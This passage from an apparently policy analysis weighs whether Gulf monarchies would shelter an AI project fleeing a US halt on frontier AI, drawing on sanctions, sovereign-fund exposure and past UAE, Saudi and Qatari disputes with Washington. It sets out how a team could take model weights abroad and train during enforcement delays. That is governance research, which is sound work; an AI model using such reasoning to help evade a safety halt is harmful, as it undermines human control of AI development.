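This rule covers a firm's subsidiaries but not its shareholders. Sanctions on G42 would therefore apply to its cloud company, Core42, but not to Mubadala, which owns part of G42, or MGX, which shares a chairman with G42. A ruler could limit the damage further by keeping the project in a small separate company with no foreign assets. That company could pay its bills in dirhams and buy parts through some of Dubai's long-established routes around sanctions. Sanctions on the project alone would probably not make the ruler expel it.

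Sanctions on a larger firm can also hurt the United States and its allies. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Rusal, a Russian company that made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium. Prices jumped, European factories feared shortages, and the Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to stop doing business with the company. It lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main owner gave up control. Sanctions on Aramco or on Abu Dhabi's state oil company would have a much larger effect on prices, especially while the war is limiting supply.

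For Saudi Arabia, a ban on lending to the government might be a greater threat. The United States barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly, in two stages in 2019 and 2021. Abu Dhabi could easily withstand such a ban, but the Saudi government sold $12 billion of dollar bonds in a single offering in January 2025 and will need far more than that to cover its next deficit. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of the government's debt carries fixed interest, and that it borrowed more than half at rates below 3 percent. A quarrel with the United States would not raise the cost of the fixed-rate debt until it came due. If lenders charged 2 percentage points more after a quarrel, borrowing to cover the 2027 deficit would add about $1 billion a year in interest, which Saudi Arabia could afford. Losing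 American buyers would matter more, particularly if European investors followed them.

The effects of sanctions on a bank could spread quickly. The Treasury can order American banks to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts. In February 2018 it proposed doing so to ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, over money laundering. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks, while the measure was still only a proposal, European regulators declared that the bank was failing.

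A big Emirati bank would be a much larger target. First Abu Dhabi Bank has assets of over $300 billion, and many Western banks and companies rely on it for business in the region. If American officials targeted it, the central bank would have to supply dollars to its customers just as other banks' customers were becoming nervous. The officials would more likely start with a small bank that handled the project's payments, as a warning to the larger ones.

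The most severe financial measure would be to freeze the state's own assets. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, mostly in Europe. The Gulf states have much more money in the United States than Russia did. PIF's American investments come to over $170 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*, reports that Mubadala also has more than 80 direct investments in the country. Mubadala managed roughly $330 billion at the end of 2024, so 44 percent would be about $145 billion. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority publishes only a range for North America, which its annual reviews have put at 45 to 60 percent, or at least $450 billion. Together the three funds probably have over $700 billion that an American order could freeze.

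Under a freeze, Abu Dhabi would still legally own its shares and buildings but could not sell them or collect the income. The funds would also lose the chance to support local banks, as QIA did in 2017. No American president has frozen the wealth of a close military partner on anything like this scale. Other governments would ask whether their own money was safe in New York. A Gulf fund that saw a freeze coming would try to sell first.

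### What the United States gets from Gulf money

Bessent said that swap lines "prevent the sale of the U.S. assets in a disorderly way" (Treasury & Risk, 2026). If the UAE ran short of dollars, its funds would have to sell American investments to raise more, and the US government would prefer to lend it the money.

Gulf money has supported American finance for half a century. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers 2026) traces this support to agreements made after 1974, under which Gulf states invested their oil earnings through Wall Street. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority helped rescue Citigroup by investing $7.5 billion, but this did not get Abu Dhabi special treatment. The fund lost most of its investment, accused the bank of misleading it, and failed to win the money back in arbitration.

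Gulf investors now own parts of all three American companies most likely to produce a fleeing project. The table draws on Powers and Hancock (2026), *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*.

| Company | Investors from the three states | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | $852 billion, by June 2026 |
| Anthropic | MGX, Mubadala, QIA | $965 billion, in May 2026 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Humain, MGX, QIA, Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding | $1.77 trillion for all of SpaceX at its listing |

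Mubadala bought its Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when the company was worth perhaps a fiftieth of what it is worth now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly been trying since early 2026 to raise $50 billion or more from the Gulf's largest funds. Companies that need that much money have a reason to argue against sanctions on the investors who provide it.

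The Gulf's share of the wider American market is small. The consultancy Global SWF expects Gulf funds to invest $136 billion worldwide in 2026, nearly half of it in the United States (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). American shares are worth over $60 trillion. If the funds stopped buying, the damage would fall mostly on AI companies, which would already need fewer new data centres because of the halt. The Times Kuwait also points out that few other markets are large enough for the funds' money.

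The promised investments are probably smaller than they look. The UAE's pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years comes to $140 billion a year, more than all the Gulf's funds together expect to invest worldwide in 2026. Saudi Arabia has pledged up to $1 trillion, more than PIF's entire assets. The totals may include trade and spending by private companies, but neither government is likely to deliver the full sum soon. A threat to cancel these pledges would therefore partly concern money they were unlikely to invest anyway.

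American officials have nevertheless bargained over the pledges. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department approved the chip sales of November 2025 only after pressing the UAE to keep its promises. A president who had advertised the investments to voters would also lose something if the UAE publicly withdrew them, whatever they were worth.

Personal ties might give Abu Dhabi's rulers more influence, though it is hard to know how much. Powers reports that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon paid half a billion dollars for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency company of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. According to The Wall Street Journal, $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies. In 2025 MGX used World Liberty's digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange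 Binance. World Liberty can invest the dollars behind that currency and keep the interest, which would be about $80 million a year at 4 percent.

The other two monarchies have ties to the president's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, who ran Middle East policy in Trump's first term. PIF put $2 billion into his investment firm soon after that term ended, and QIA and the Abu Dhabi company Lunate added $1.5 billion in 2024.

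Such connections would help a ruler most when he was bargaining for something the president could present as a success, and less if he were defying a halt the president had ordered. Just Security expected scrutiny of these deals to grow if Congress changed hands in November 2026, which it did. A president under investigation for taking Emirati money might punish Abu Dhabi more harshly to show that nobody had bought him. The ties are also to one family, so a later president would have no reason to honour them.

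### Would a shareholder want to shelter the company?

A halt would probably reduce the value of the Gulf funds' AI shares, which gives the funds a reason to want the work to continue somewhere. Sheltering a project would be a poor way to recover that value. If a team left Anthropic for Abu Dhabi with a copy of the weights, Anthropic would lose its researchers and its secrets. Mubadala, as a shareholder, would lose more money unless it also received shares in the new company. Other shareholders, including Amazon and Google, would sue. Gulf investors also could not vote to move the whole company, because Anthropic's founders and a trust hold special shares that leave outside investors with very little say.

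The halt might even help shareholders by cutting AI companies' costs. These companies spend most of their money on computing, much of it to train new models before their rivals do. If a halt stopped all of them from training but let them keep selling their existing models, each could save the training money without falling behind. Investors would then want the halt enforced everywhere, including in the Gulf. But the companies would still owe payments on their long computing contracts, and their customers might switch to foreign models that kept improving.

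Sheltering an AI project could be a bad bet for a Gulf fund even if the United States were unlikely to freeze the fund's assets. As a rough illustration, suppose Abu Dhabi's funds have $900 billion in the United States (45 percent of $2 trillion), including $50 billion in AI developers. Suppose also that a halt halves the value of those AI shares, a loss of $25 billion, and that sheltering one project recovers $10 billion through shares in the new company. If the United States responds by freezing all the funds' US assets for several years, the delay and lost opportunities cost them a tenth of the total, or $90 billion. On average, the funds then lose by sheltering the project if the chance of a freeze is above 10 ÷ 90, or about 11 percent.

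The project might instead do so well in Abu Dhabi that the United States gives up the halt and the AI shares recover all $25 billion. If the ruler is certain that the halt will collapse, the break-even chance rises to 28 percent. If he sees a 50 percent chance of collapse and expects to gain nothing otherwise, the break-even chance is only 14 percent. These figures depend heavily on how broadly the United States would punish the host. If it sanctioned only the project's company, the funds would have little to lose.

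The funds' managers would therefore usually advise against the project, though a ruler who thought it would bring a decisive advantage might consider $90 billion a fair price.

A ruler who planned to accept could protect himself by moving money before the offer became public. He could sell American shares and buy gold, or shift deposits to banks in Asia. But the funds hold much of their American wealth in private companies, property and long-term partnerships, which take months or years to sell and often fetch less if sold in a hurry. The US Treasury also publishes monthly figures on foreign holdings of American securities by country. If the UAE sold $100 billion of them within a few months without an obvious need for cash, American officials would want to know why.

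## What the three states did when Washington objected before

A ruler who moved his money out of the United States would be preparing for a punishment that no American president has yet imposed on a Gulf monarchy. In earlier disputes, American officials usually offered or withheld something specific, such as chips, fighter jets or access to banks. The monarchies' concessions lasted anywhere from weeks to years, and Saudi Arabia once held out until the Americans improved their terms.

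### G42 and its Chinese partners

In 2023 G42 wanted Nvidia's best chips but still used Chinese equipment in its data centres. It also owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including an estimated $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

American officials wanted G42 to give up these ties. According to The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, White House officials reportedly raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that G42 reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department the same year that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures. If it complied, it could hope for chips and an American partner.

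The CIA also sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi that year to judge whether the United States could trust G42. Emirati officials learned from Gannon what they had to change, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

G42 sold its shares in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies in November 2023. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that G42 representatives told its American researchers the company had also scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers strip out Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The White House welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out, according to Lim's *The White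 House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024). The US government approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 the same year, according to Semafor.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. CSIS judged this closer to a reorganisation than a true sale. It also found it odd that China had not complained in public about the loss of Huawei's business, and wondered whether the two governments had a quiet agreement.

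A more serious allegation came in October 2025. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relays a Financial Times report that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 of G42 technology reaching Huawei, and that the Chinese military used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank generally hawkish on China, calls the report unconfirmed. The alleged transfer came before G42's promises, so it does not show that the company broke them. But the US government knew of the allegation when it approved the chips.

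No public report appears to show Huawei equipment back in G42's data centres, so the company seems to have kept its word for three years. The rest of the Emirati state did not make the same break. In February 2024, the month G42 announced it had left China, the state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that included data centres. CSIS notes that e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, which builds data centres for G42 and Microsoft. One senior Emirati official told the researchers that the UAE had to break with China in "that isolated part of our economy", and another called a complete break "anathema".

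Emirati officials repeatedly told the researchers that they chose the American side in AI mainly because they thought the United States was ahead. G42 was therefore exchanging a weaker supplier for a stronger one. A US government enforcing a halt would be asking the UAE to give up the stronger technology, with no better supplier to offer.

### Khalifa port and the fighter jets

The Chinese state company COSCO and an Emirati state company run a container terminal at Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi. The UAE profits from Chinese trade through its ports, and China is its largest trading partner. By 2021 US officials had spent at least a year watching construction at the port that they believed was for a Chinese military facility. CNN (2021) reported that US intelligence had also seen ships enter the port that were disguised as commercial vessels but were of a type the Chinese military uses to collect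 signals intelligence.

The Trump and Biden administrations both asked the UAE to stop the work. They could offer an unusually large inducement, a planned $23 billion sale of 50 F-35 stealth fighters, Reaper drones and munitions. Newspaper sources cited by the Middle East Institute said construction stopped only after the Americans threatened to end the F-35 deal. In December 2021 Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, confirmed that the UAE had stopped the work but insisted that the facilities "were not really military".

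The UAE did not get the F-35s. Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*, writes that the Biden administration froze the sale in 2021 and that experts disagreed three years later about whether it was still possible. The UAE suspended the talks itself in December 2021 because it objected to American conditions on how it could use the aircraft, and then bought Chinese training jets.

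The halt in construction may have lasted only about a year. Classified US documents leaked in 2023 described new work at the port. According to the South China Morning Post, they mentioned a walled storage site for the Chinese military that might recently have been connected to municipal water and power. If that is right, Emirati utilities must have helped, so the authorities almost certainly knew about it. Emirati officials said they had found no evidence for the American suspicions.

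The port may not have been the only such site. In Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, two former US officials said that around 2020, after the UAE refused Americans access to part of a base in Abu Dhabi, the United States concluded that Chinese military personnel were there. Both spoke anonymously, and neither explained how the United States reached that conclusion. If they were right, the UAE took the risk of hosting Chinese forces about 20 miles from an American air base.

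An Emirati ruler might also compare his treatment with Saudi Arabia's. In September 2026 the State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35s to the kingdom for $24.3 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The approval came despite Pentagon assessments, described in Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026), that Saudi Arabia's military ties with China and its Chinese telecoms equipment could expose the aircraft's secrets. The sale was expected to face opposition in Congress, according to the Irish Times' *Trump administration approves $24bn sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Similar worries had helped block the sale to the UAE under a different president, before the United States needed Gulf help in a war with Iran.

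### Uranium enrichment

US efforts to limit nuclear technology may be the closest parallel to a halt on AI, because they aimed to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or, if it enriches further, material for a bomb. A country can also get bomb material by reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium.

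In 2009 the UAE wanted nuclear power and needed a "123 agreement", which US law requires before American companies can export reactors or major nuclear parts. The United States asked it to promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel at home. The UAE had already offered this in a 2008 policy paper, so the Americans did not have to press hard. The UAE has kept the promise for 17 years. A South Korean consortium has built it four reactors, which use some American technology and supply about a quarter of its electricity.

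The UAE gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium, because it had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel abroad. The agreement also entitles it to ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East better ones.

Saudi Arabia also wanted reactors, but it wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. American negotiators asked for the terms the UAE had accepted, known as the "gold standard", and he refused. The Biden administration then made a nuclear agreement part of a larger package in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel, but the Gaza war made that package unattainable. Throughout the talks, Saudi Arabia could point to China and Russia as other possible suppliers.

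In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement on terms much closer to what the kingdom had wanted. De Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, describes the main provisions that had become public:

- The agreement is expected to last 30 years and gives American companies the leading role in building the Saudi nuclear industry.
- A joint study lasting two years will consider whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia is justified and commercially viable. If it is, the kingdom could get an enrichment plant.
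- If the United States decides against enrichment after the study, Saudi Arabia may not enrich alone or with another country for ten years.

The Week's *A new arms race?* (2026) adds that the agreement does not require the "additional protocol", which gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear sites. But President Trump attached a late condition that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords and so recognise Israel. Mills (2026), in *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal*, warns that such conditions could wreck the agreement. The administration sent it to Congress in August. Two committees had 90 days to review it after returning from recess, according to Parks (2026), in *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*.

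It is therefore too early to judge Saudi compliance, but the crown prince has already got more by refusing for eight years than the UAE got by agreeing at once. He could wait because a reactor is still useful if it arrives a decade late. An AI team could not wait that long, because it would have nothing worth selling after eight years of negotiations.

### Russian money and goods in Dubai

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russians moved money, companies and families to Dubai and bought property there. Traders in Dubai shipped goods to Russia that Western companies would no longer sell there. The Free Russia Foundation, a campaign group, calculated that Emirati exports of electronic parts to Russia rose more than sevenfold in 2022, to nearly $283 million.

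American officials asked the UAE to stop helping Russia avoid sanctions, especially by re-exporting electronics that Russia could use in weapons. They sent several Treasury delegations and sanctioned individual companies in Dubai. The UAE never adopted the Western sanctions, but it gave in to pressure over the Abu Dhabi branch of MTS, a Russian bank. The United States and Britain sanctioned MTS in February 2023, and about five weeks later the UAE's central bank withdrew the branch's licence and ordered it to close.

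The threat with the widest effect came in December 2023, when President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Russian companies soon complained that banks in Dubai were delaying payments and closing accounts. Trade continued through smaller firms, which the United States kept sanctioning one by one, but it did not punish the Emirati government. When the US eased its chip rules for the UAE in July 2026, Just Security found no visible Emirati concession on Russia in return.

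The UAE responded more fully to a different kind of pressure. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the UAE on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The United States is an influential member but does not control the list. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that such a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

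The task force asked for more money-laundering investigations, better information about who owned companies, and more help for foreign police. Emirati authorities set up new courts and inspection teams, imposed fines, and got the country off the list in February 2024, after just under two years. They worked hard to get off it even though foreign direct investment in the UAE reached a record in 2023. The task force did not require the UAE to join the sanctions on Russia, so the UAE could meet its requirements and keep most of the trade.

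### Unwelcome guests in Doha

Qatar has hosted two armed movements that the United States opposed, and says it did so partly at American request. Hamas, the Palestinian group that the US lists as a terrorist organisation, opened a political office in Doha in 2012. Qatari officials say the US government wanted an indirect way to talk to the group. The Taliban opened an office in 2013 with American support. In Doha in 2020, American negotiators signed the agreement to withdraw from Afghanistan. Hosting the two movements gave Qatar influence and gave American presidents a reason to protect it.

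American requests to Qatar changed after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The US first used Qatar to negotiate over hostages, while some senators proposed reviewing Qatar's status as a major non-NATO ally. In November 2024, after Hamas rejected a hostage proposal, American officials told Qatar that Hamas's leaders were no longer welcome there. Qatar suspended its mediation, and several Hamas leaders reportedly left for Turkey, but Qatar said it had not permanently closed the group's Doha office. Two months later, Hamas took part in the Doha talks that produced a ceasefire.

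The United States took nothing away from Qatar for hosting Hamas, and President Trump cited Qatar's mediation as one reason for his 2025 order to defend the country. But Qatar had always presented the Hamas office as a service to the Americans, so the case is better evidence that a state can host with US consent than that it can defy a halt. A Qatari ruler might offer to keep a fleeing team in Doha, where American officials could visit it, and remind them that the United States had asked for such favours before.

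Qatar has also made concessions quickly when it felt vulnerable. In July 2017, five weeks after its neighbours cut ties with it over alleged support for terrorism, Qatar signed an agreement with the United States on stopping terrorist financing.

### Companies that moved under pressure

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in China in 2017. The company left as Chinese regulators cracked down on the industry, and for years it said it had no headquarters. Zhao settled in Dubai, which wanted to become a centre for cryptocurrency and gave Binance a provisional licence in March 2022. American authorities were already investigating the company for letting customers evade sanctions and money-laundering checks.

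There is no public evidence that the US government asked the UAE to expel Binance or hand over Zhao, who had become an Emirati citizen. The US put pressure on the company instead. In November 2023 Zhao flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to a money-laundering offence, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion. He served four months in prison. Five months after the plea, Binance obtained a full licence in Dubai, for which Zhao reportedly gave up his voting control of the local company. In 2025 MGX bought its $2 billion stake in Binance while American monitors were still supervising the exchange, and President Trump pardoned Zhao that October.

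For about two years, the UAE sheltered a company wanted by American prosecutors and faced no visible consequences. Zhao surrendered because he wanted to keep a business that relied on banks and customers around the world. A fleeing AI project with one rich host and no foreign customers would have less reason to settle.

The messaging company Telegram came to Dubai in 2017. Its founder, Pavel Durov, had left Russia three years earlier after refusing to give the authorities data on Ukrainian protesters. The UAE made him a citizen in 2021. He has said that only about 30 engineers run the service, so a Gulf state has already hosted a small foreign team running software for hundreds of millions of people. French police arrested him at an airport near Paris in August 2024 over crimes committed on Telegram. The UAE asked for consular access but could not get him released at once, and Telegram soon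 began giving police more data about its users. Durov's case shows how readily the UAE takes in such companies, but it doesn't show how the UAE would answer the United States, because the governments pressing him were Russian and French.

### Which kinds of pressure worked

Gulf states may give way to Washington on large, visible activities that the state runs, while tolerating small private ones that they can deny knowing about. The cases fit this reading only partly.

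| Case | Who ran it | Visibility | Response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's Chinese ties | State-backed company | Public | Cut them | Three years so far |
| Khalifa port | State companies | Secret | Stopped work | About a year, if the leaks are right |
| Emirati enrichment | State | Public | Gave it up | 17 years so far |
| Saudi enrichment | State | Public | Refused, then accepted limits | Not yet tested |
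| MTS Bank branch | Russian bank with an Emirati licence | Public | Withdrew the licence | No return reported |
| Trade with Russia | Mostly private traders | Partly hidden | Banks grew stricter | Never complete |
| Hamas office | Guests of the state | Public | Asked leaders to leave | About two months |
| Binance | Private company | Public | Let it stay | No request known |

G42, the Russian bank and the Dubai traders behaved as that reading predicts, but four other cases fit it less well. Saudi Arabia openly refused on enrichment, and Qatar openly hosted Hamas. Binance was private but large, and the port was a state matter that the UAE seems to have returned to once it could hope to go unnoticed.

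The cases better fit the explanation that a state kept its promise for as long as the United States could check it and still had something to give. G42 needs new chips every year, and Americans can walk through its data centres. Emirati banks need their New York accounts every day, but a trader with a warehouse and a little cash can do without one. At the port, the main reward was gone by the end of 2021, and inspectors had no regular access.

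On that reasoning, a Gulf ruler would find it hard to keep a project at Stargate UAE after the United States objected. A small private company on an unremarkable site would have a better chance of staying, particularly if its founders had become citizens. But American officials tolerated small traders and cryptocurrency firms partly because none of them could do much harm. They would search harder for an AI team they thought might endanger the world.

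Even when US pressure worked, it took time. G42 sold its Chinese shares about five months after White House officials reportedly spoke to Sheikh Tahnoon. In five months, a team could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ operations each on the 35,000 chips that the US approved for G42 in 2025. A ruler who planned to give in could therefore let the project finish a good deal of work first.

The Washington Institute argues that American pressure over G42 succeeded because officials raised specific worries about one company and let Emirati officials adjust its ties to particular Chinese firms. It says an attack on all of G42 would have failed because the company mattered too much to the UAE's plans. The same approach would suit a dispute over a fleeing project. American officials could privately ask the UAE to remove one team, without targeting the rest of the Emirati AI industry.

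### How the record could mislead

These disputes would be a poor basis for estimating how severely the United States would punish a Gulf state for hosting the project, because none of them was about a technology that the United States had forbidden its own companies to develop. A ruler might still conclude from them that severe punishment is rare. The United States withheld jets and sanctioned traders, but it did not withdraw its troops, freeze a sovereign fund or cut off a major Gulf bank. It named the UAE a major defence partner two years after learning of the alleged missile technology. In the earlier numerical example, hosting beat a plain refusal once the ruler put the chance of severe punishment below 30 percent, and this history could easily lead him to a lower figure.

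The public record also leaves out arrangements that nobody discovered. Suppose Gulf states had made 20 secret arrangements that the United States would oppose, American officials found ten, and the hosts then ended eight. The recorded compliance rate would be 80 percent, but only 40 percent of the arrangements would have ended. The record can also understate compliance, because a ruler who turned down a Chinese base to avoid American anger would leave no dispute to count. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the eight cases here cannot give a reliable rate.

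The cases are also spread unevenly across the three states. Most concern the UAE, and the best evidence on Saudi Arabia comes from one negotiation over nuclear power. Qatar's cases are about mediation and terrorism, not technology, so a Qatari decision on an AI project would be the first of its kind.

The prizes were small as well. G42 gave up some shares and ageing equipment, and received a $1.5 billion investment and a route to better chips. The UAE lost at most a storage site by stopping work at the port. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* warned in 2025 that Gulf governments might behave differently if AI became so important that they felt they had to control more of it. They could then stop payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. A ruler would be in that situation if he believed that one team could give him the most powerful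 technology in the world. None of the three states' rulers has ever had to choose between such a prize and the United States.

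## How the answer depends on the kind of halt

A ruler choosing between hosting a leading AI project and keeping good relations with the United States would want to know who backed the halt. He could expect a president's order to end sooner than an act of Congress, and he would have few allies if China also wanted the project closed. No such halt exists yet, but campaigners and politicians have drafted laws, a lawsuit and treaties that would create one.

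| Halt | Who could end it | Who could act against a host | Who might still sell chips or take the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Any later president, or a court | The president | US allies, China |
| US statute | Congress, usually with the president, or a court | Prosecutors, and the president if willing | US allies, China |
| United States and allies | Each member for itself | Several governments | China |
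| United States, allies and China | Either of the two powers, in practice | Both powers | Almost nobody |

### An executive order

President Trump opposes a general halt. In September 2026 he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). The same week he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). If he ordered a halt anyway, something serious would have changed his mind, and that might make a Gulf ruler fear the technology more.

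A president also controls export rules, sanctions and troop deployments, so he could move against a host within days. His legal position at home would be weaker. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court struck the order down within eight weeks because Congress had not authorised it. A successor can also cancel an order. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. If Trump ordered a halt in early 2027, the next president could revoke it about two years later.

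If the halt covered only American companies, the project could also go to France or Japan, where it would draw less suspicion than in the Gulf. A Gulf ruler would look less defiant if the French government were also interested in hosting it, but the United States would offer him less to refuse.

### A statute or a court order

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that only matches people across a wide range of tasks. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill's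 supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Some of the staff a fleeing project would need might therefore welcome the halt and stay where they are.

The sponsors' summary contains no rule for work that moves abroad. Under the proposal, anyone who tries to "violate or circumvent" the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. Moving a training run to Abu Dhabi looks like circumvention. But American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so a defence lawyer could argue that the pause doesn't apply there. Congress could prevent that argument by stating that the law covers Americans and American-owned companies abroad.

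The bill would also make it US policy to use agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. This would give officials a mandate to press a host government, though the summary lists no penalties for foreign governments. Congress has paid little attention to AI work leaving the country. The AI Sovereignty Act, a 2025 bill, would require the Commerce Department to report within 240 days on which countries are receiving that work, according to congress.wiki (2025).

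Another bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, could hurt the Gulf even if no project tried to move there. It would stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack laws protecting workers, protecting the environment and protecting people from AI's dangers. All three monarchies ban or tightly restrict trade unions, so they would struggle to meet the standard on workers. A ruler who had already lost his supply of chips would have less to lose by hosting a project, but he might instead pass his own halt law to get the chips back.

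Cappelletti thought the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November makes it more likely to pass, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

Gulf governments would expect a law to last longer than an order but would be less certain of its enforcement. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but Trump suspended enforcement for a year while he arranged a sale. Abu Dhabi's MGX received 15 percent of the new American company, so the emirate has profited from Trump's refusal to enforce the law on time.

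Congress can also order sanctions, but the president can delay them. A 2017 law required penalties for buyers of major Russian weapons. Turkey received Russian air defence missiles in July 2019. Trump soon removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, but he waited until December 2020 to impose the sanctions. In a delay of the same 17 months, a team with 35,000 Blackwell chips could complete about 15 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

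A judge could impose a halt that neither the president nor Congress wanted. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite the companies' own warnings about the technology.

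A halt by court order would deter a Gulf ruler least. A judge can fine a company for contempt but cannot delay a shipment of interceptors to the country hosting it, and a president who disliked the ruling might even be glad to see the work continue in a friendly country. The order would normally bind the companies and people acting with them. Researchers who resigned and joined a new Emirati company could argue that it did not cover them, at least if they took none of their employer's files. However, a higher court might suspend the order before the ruler had to decide anything.

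### A halt by the United States and its allies

No allied government appears to have proposed a joint halt. Some British lawmakers want to ban superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Allies could make hosting much harder by joining the halt. The Netherlands and Japan supply chipmaking equipment, Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors, and South Korea makes most of the memory chips they use. French and South Korean help with air defence would also become less dependable. Gulf rulers might still see the halt as a Western policy that did not concern them, as the UAE saw the sanctions on Russia.

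An allied halt might formally survive a change of US president but become much harder to enforce. After Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany stayed in it, but their large companies pulled out of Iran because they feared American sanctions. If the United States dropped a halt, its allies would have similar trouble making a Gulf state respect it.

The UAE and Qatar already belong to Pax Silica, a group that includes many of these countries. The United States launched it in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. Its members include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Taiwan has guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The UAE joined in January 2026, according to its embassy in Washington, and Qatar joined early that year. Saudi Arabia was not on the member list in *US expands Pax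 Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026), published that June. Singapore's digital ministry calls the founding declaration "non-binding" (MDDI, 2025).

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Saudi Arabia did not sign. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and a proposal for five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Both declarations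 are about protecting supply chains, and neither obliges a member to enforce a halt.

American diplomats could still use the San Francisco Declaration, which aims in part to prevent the unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology. If a team took model weights to Doha against a US order, the diplomats could describe that as an unauthorised transfer and raise it in a working group. With Saudi Arabia, they would have to rely on bilateral agreements.

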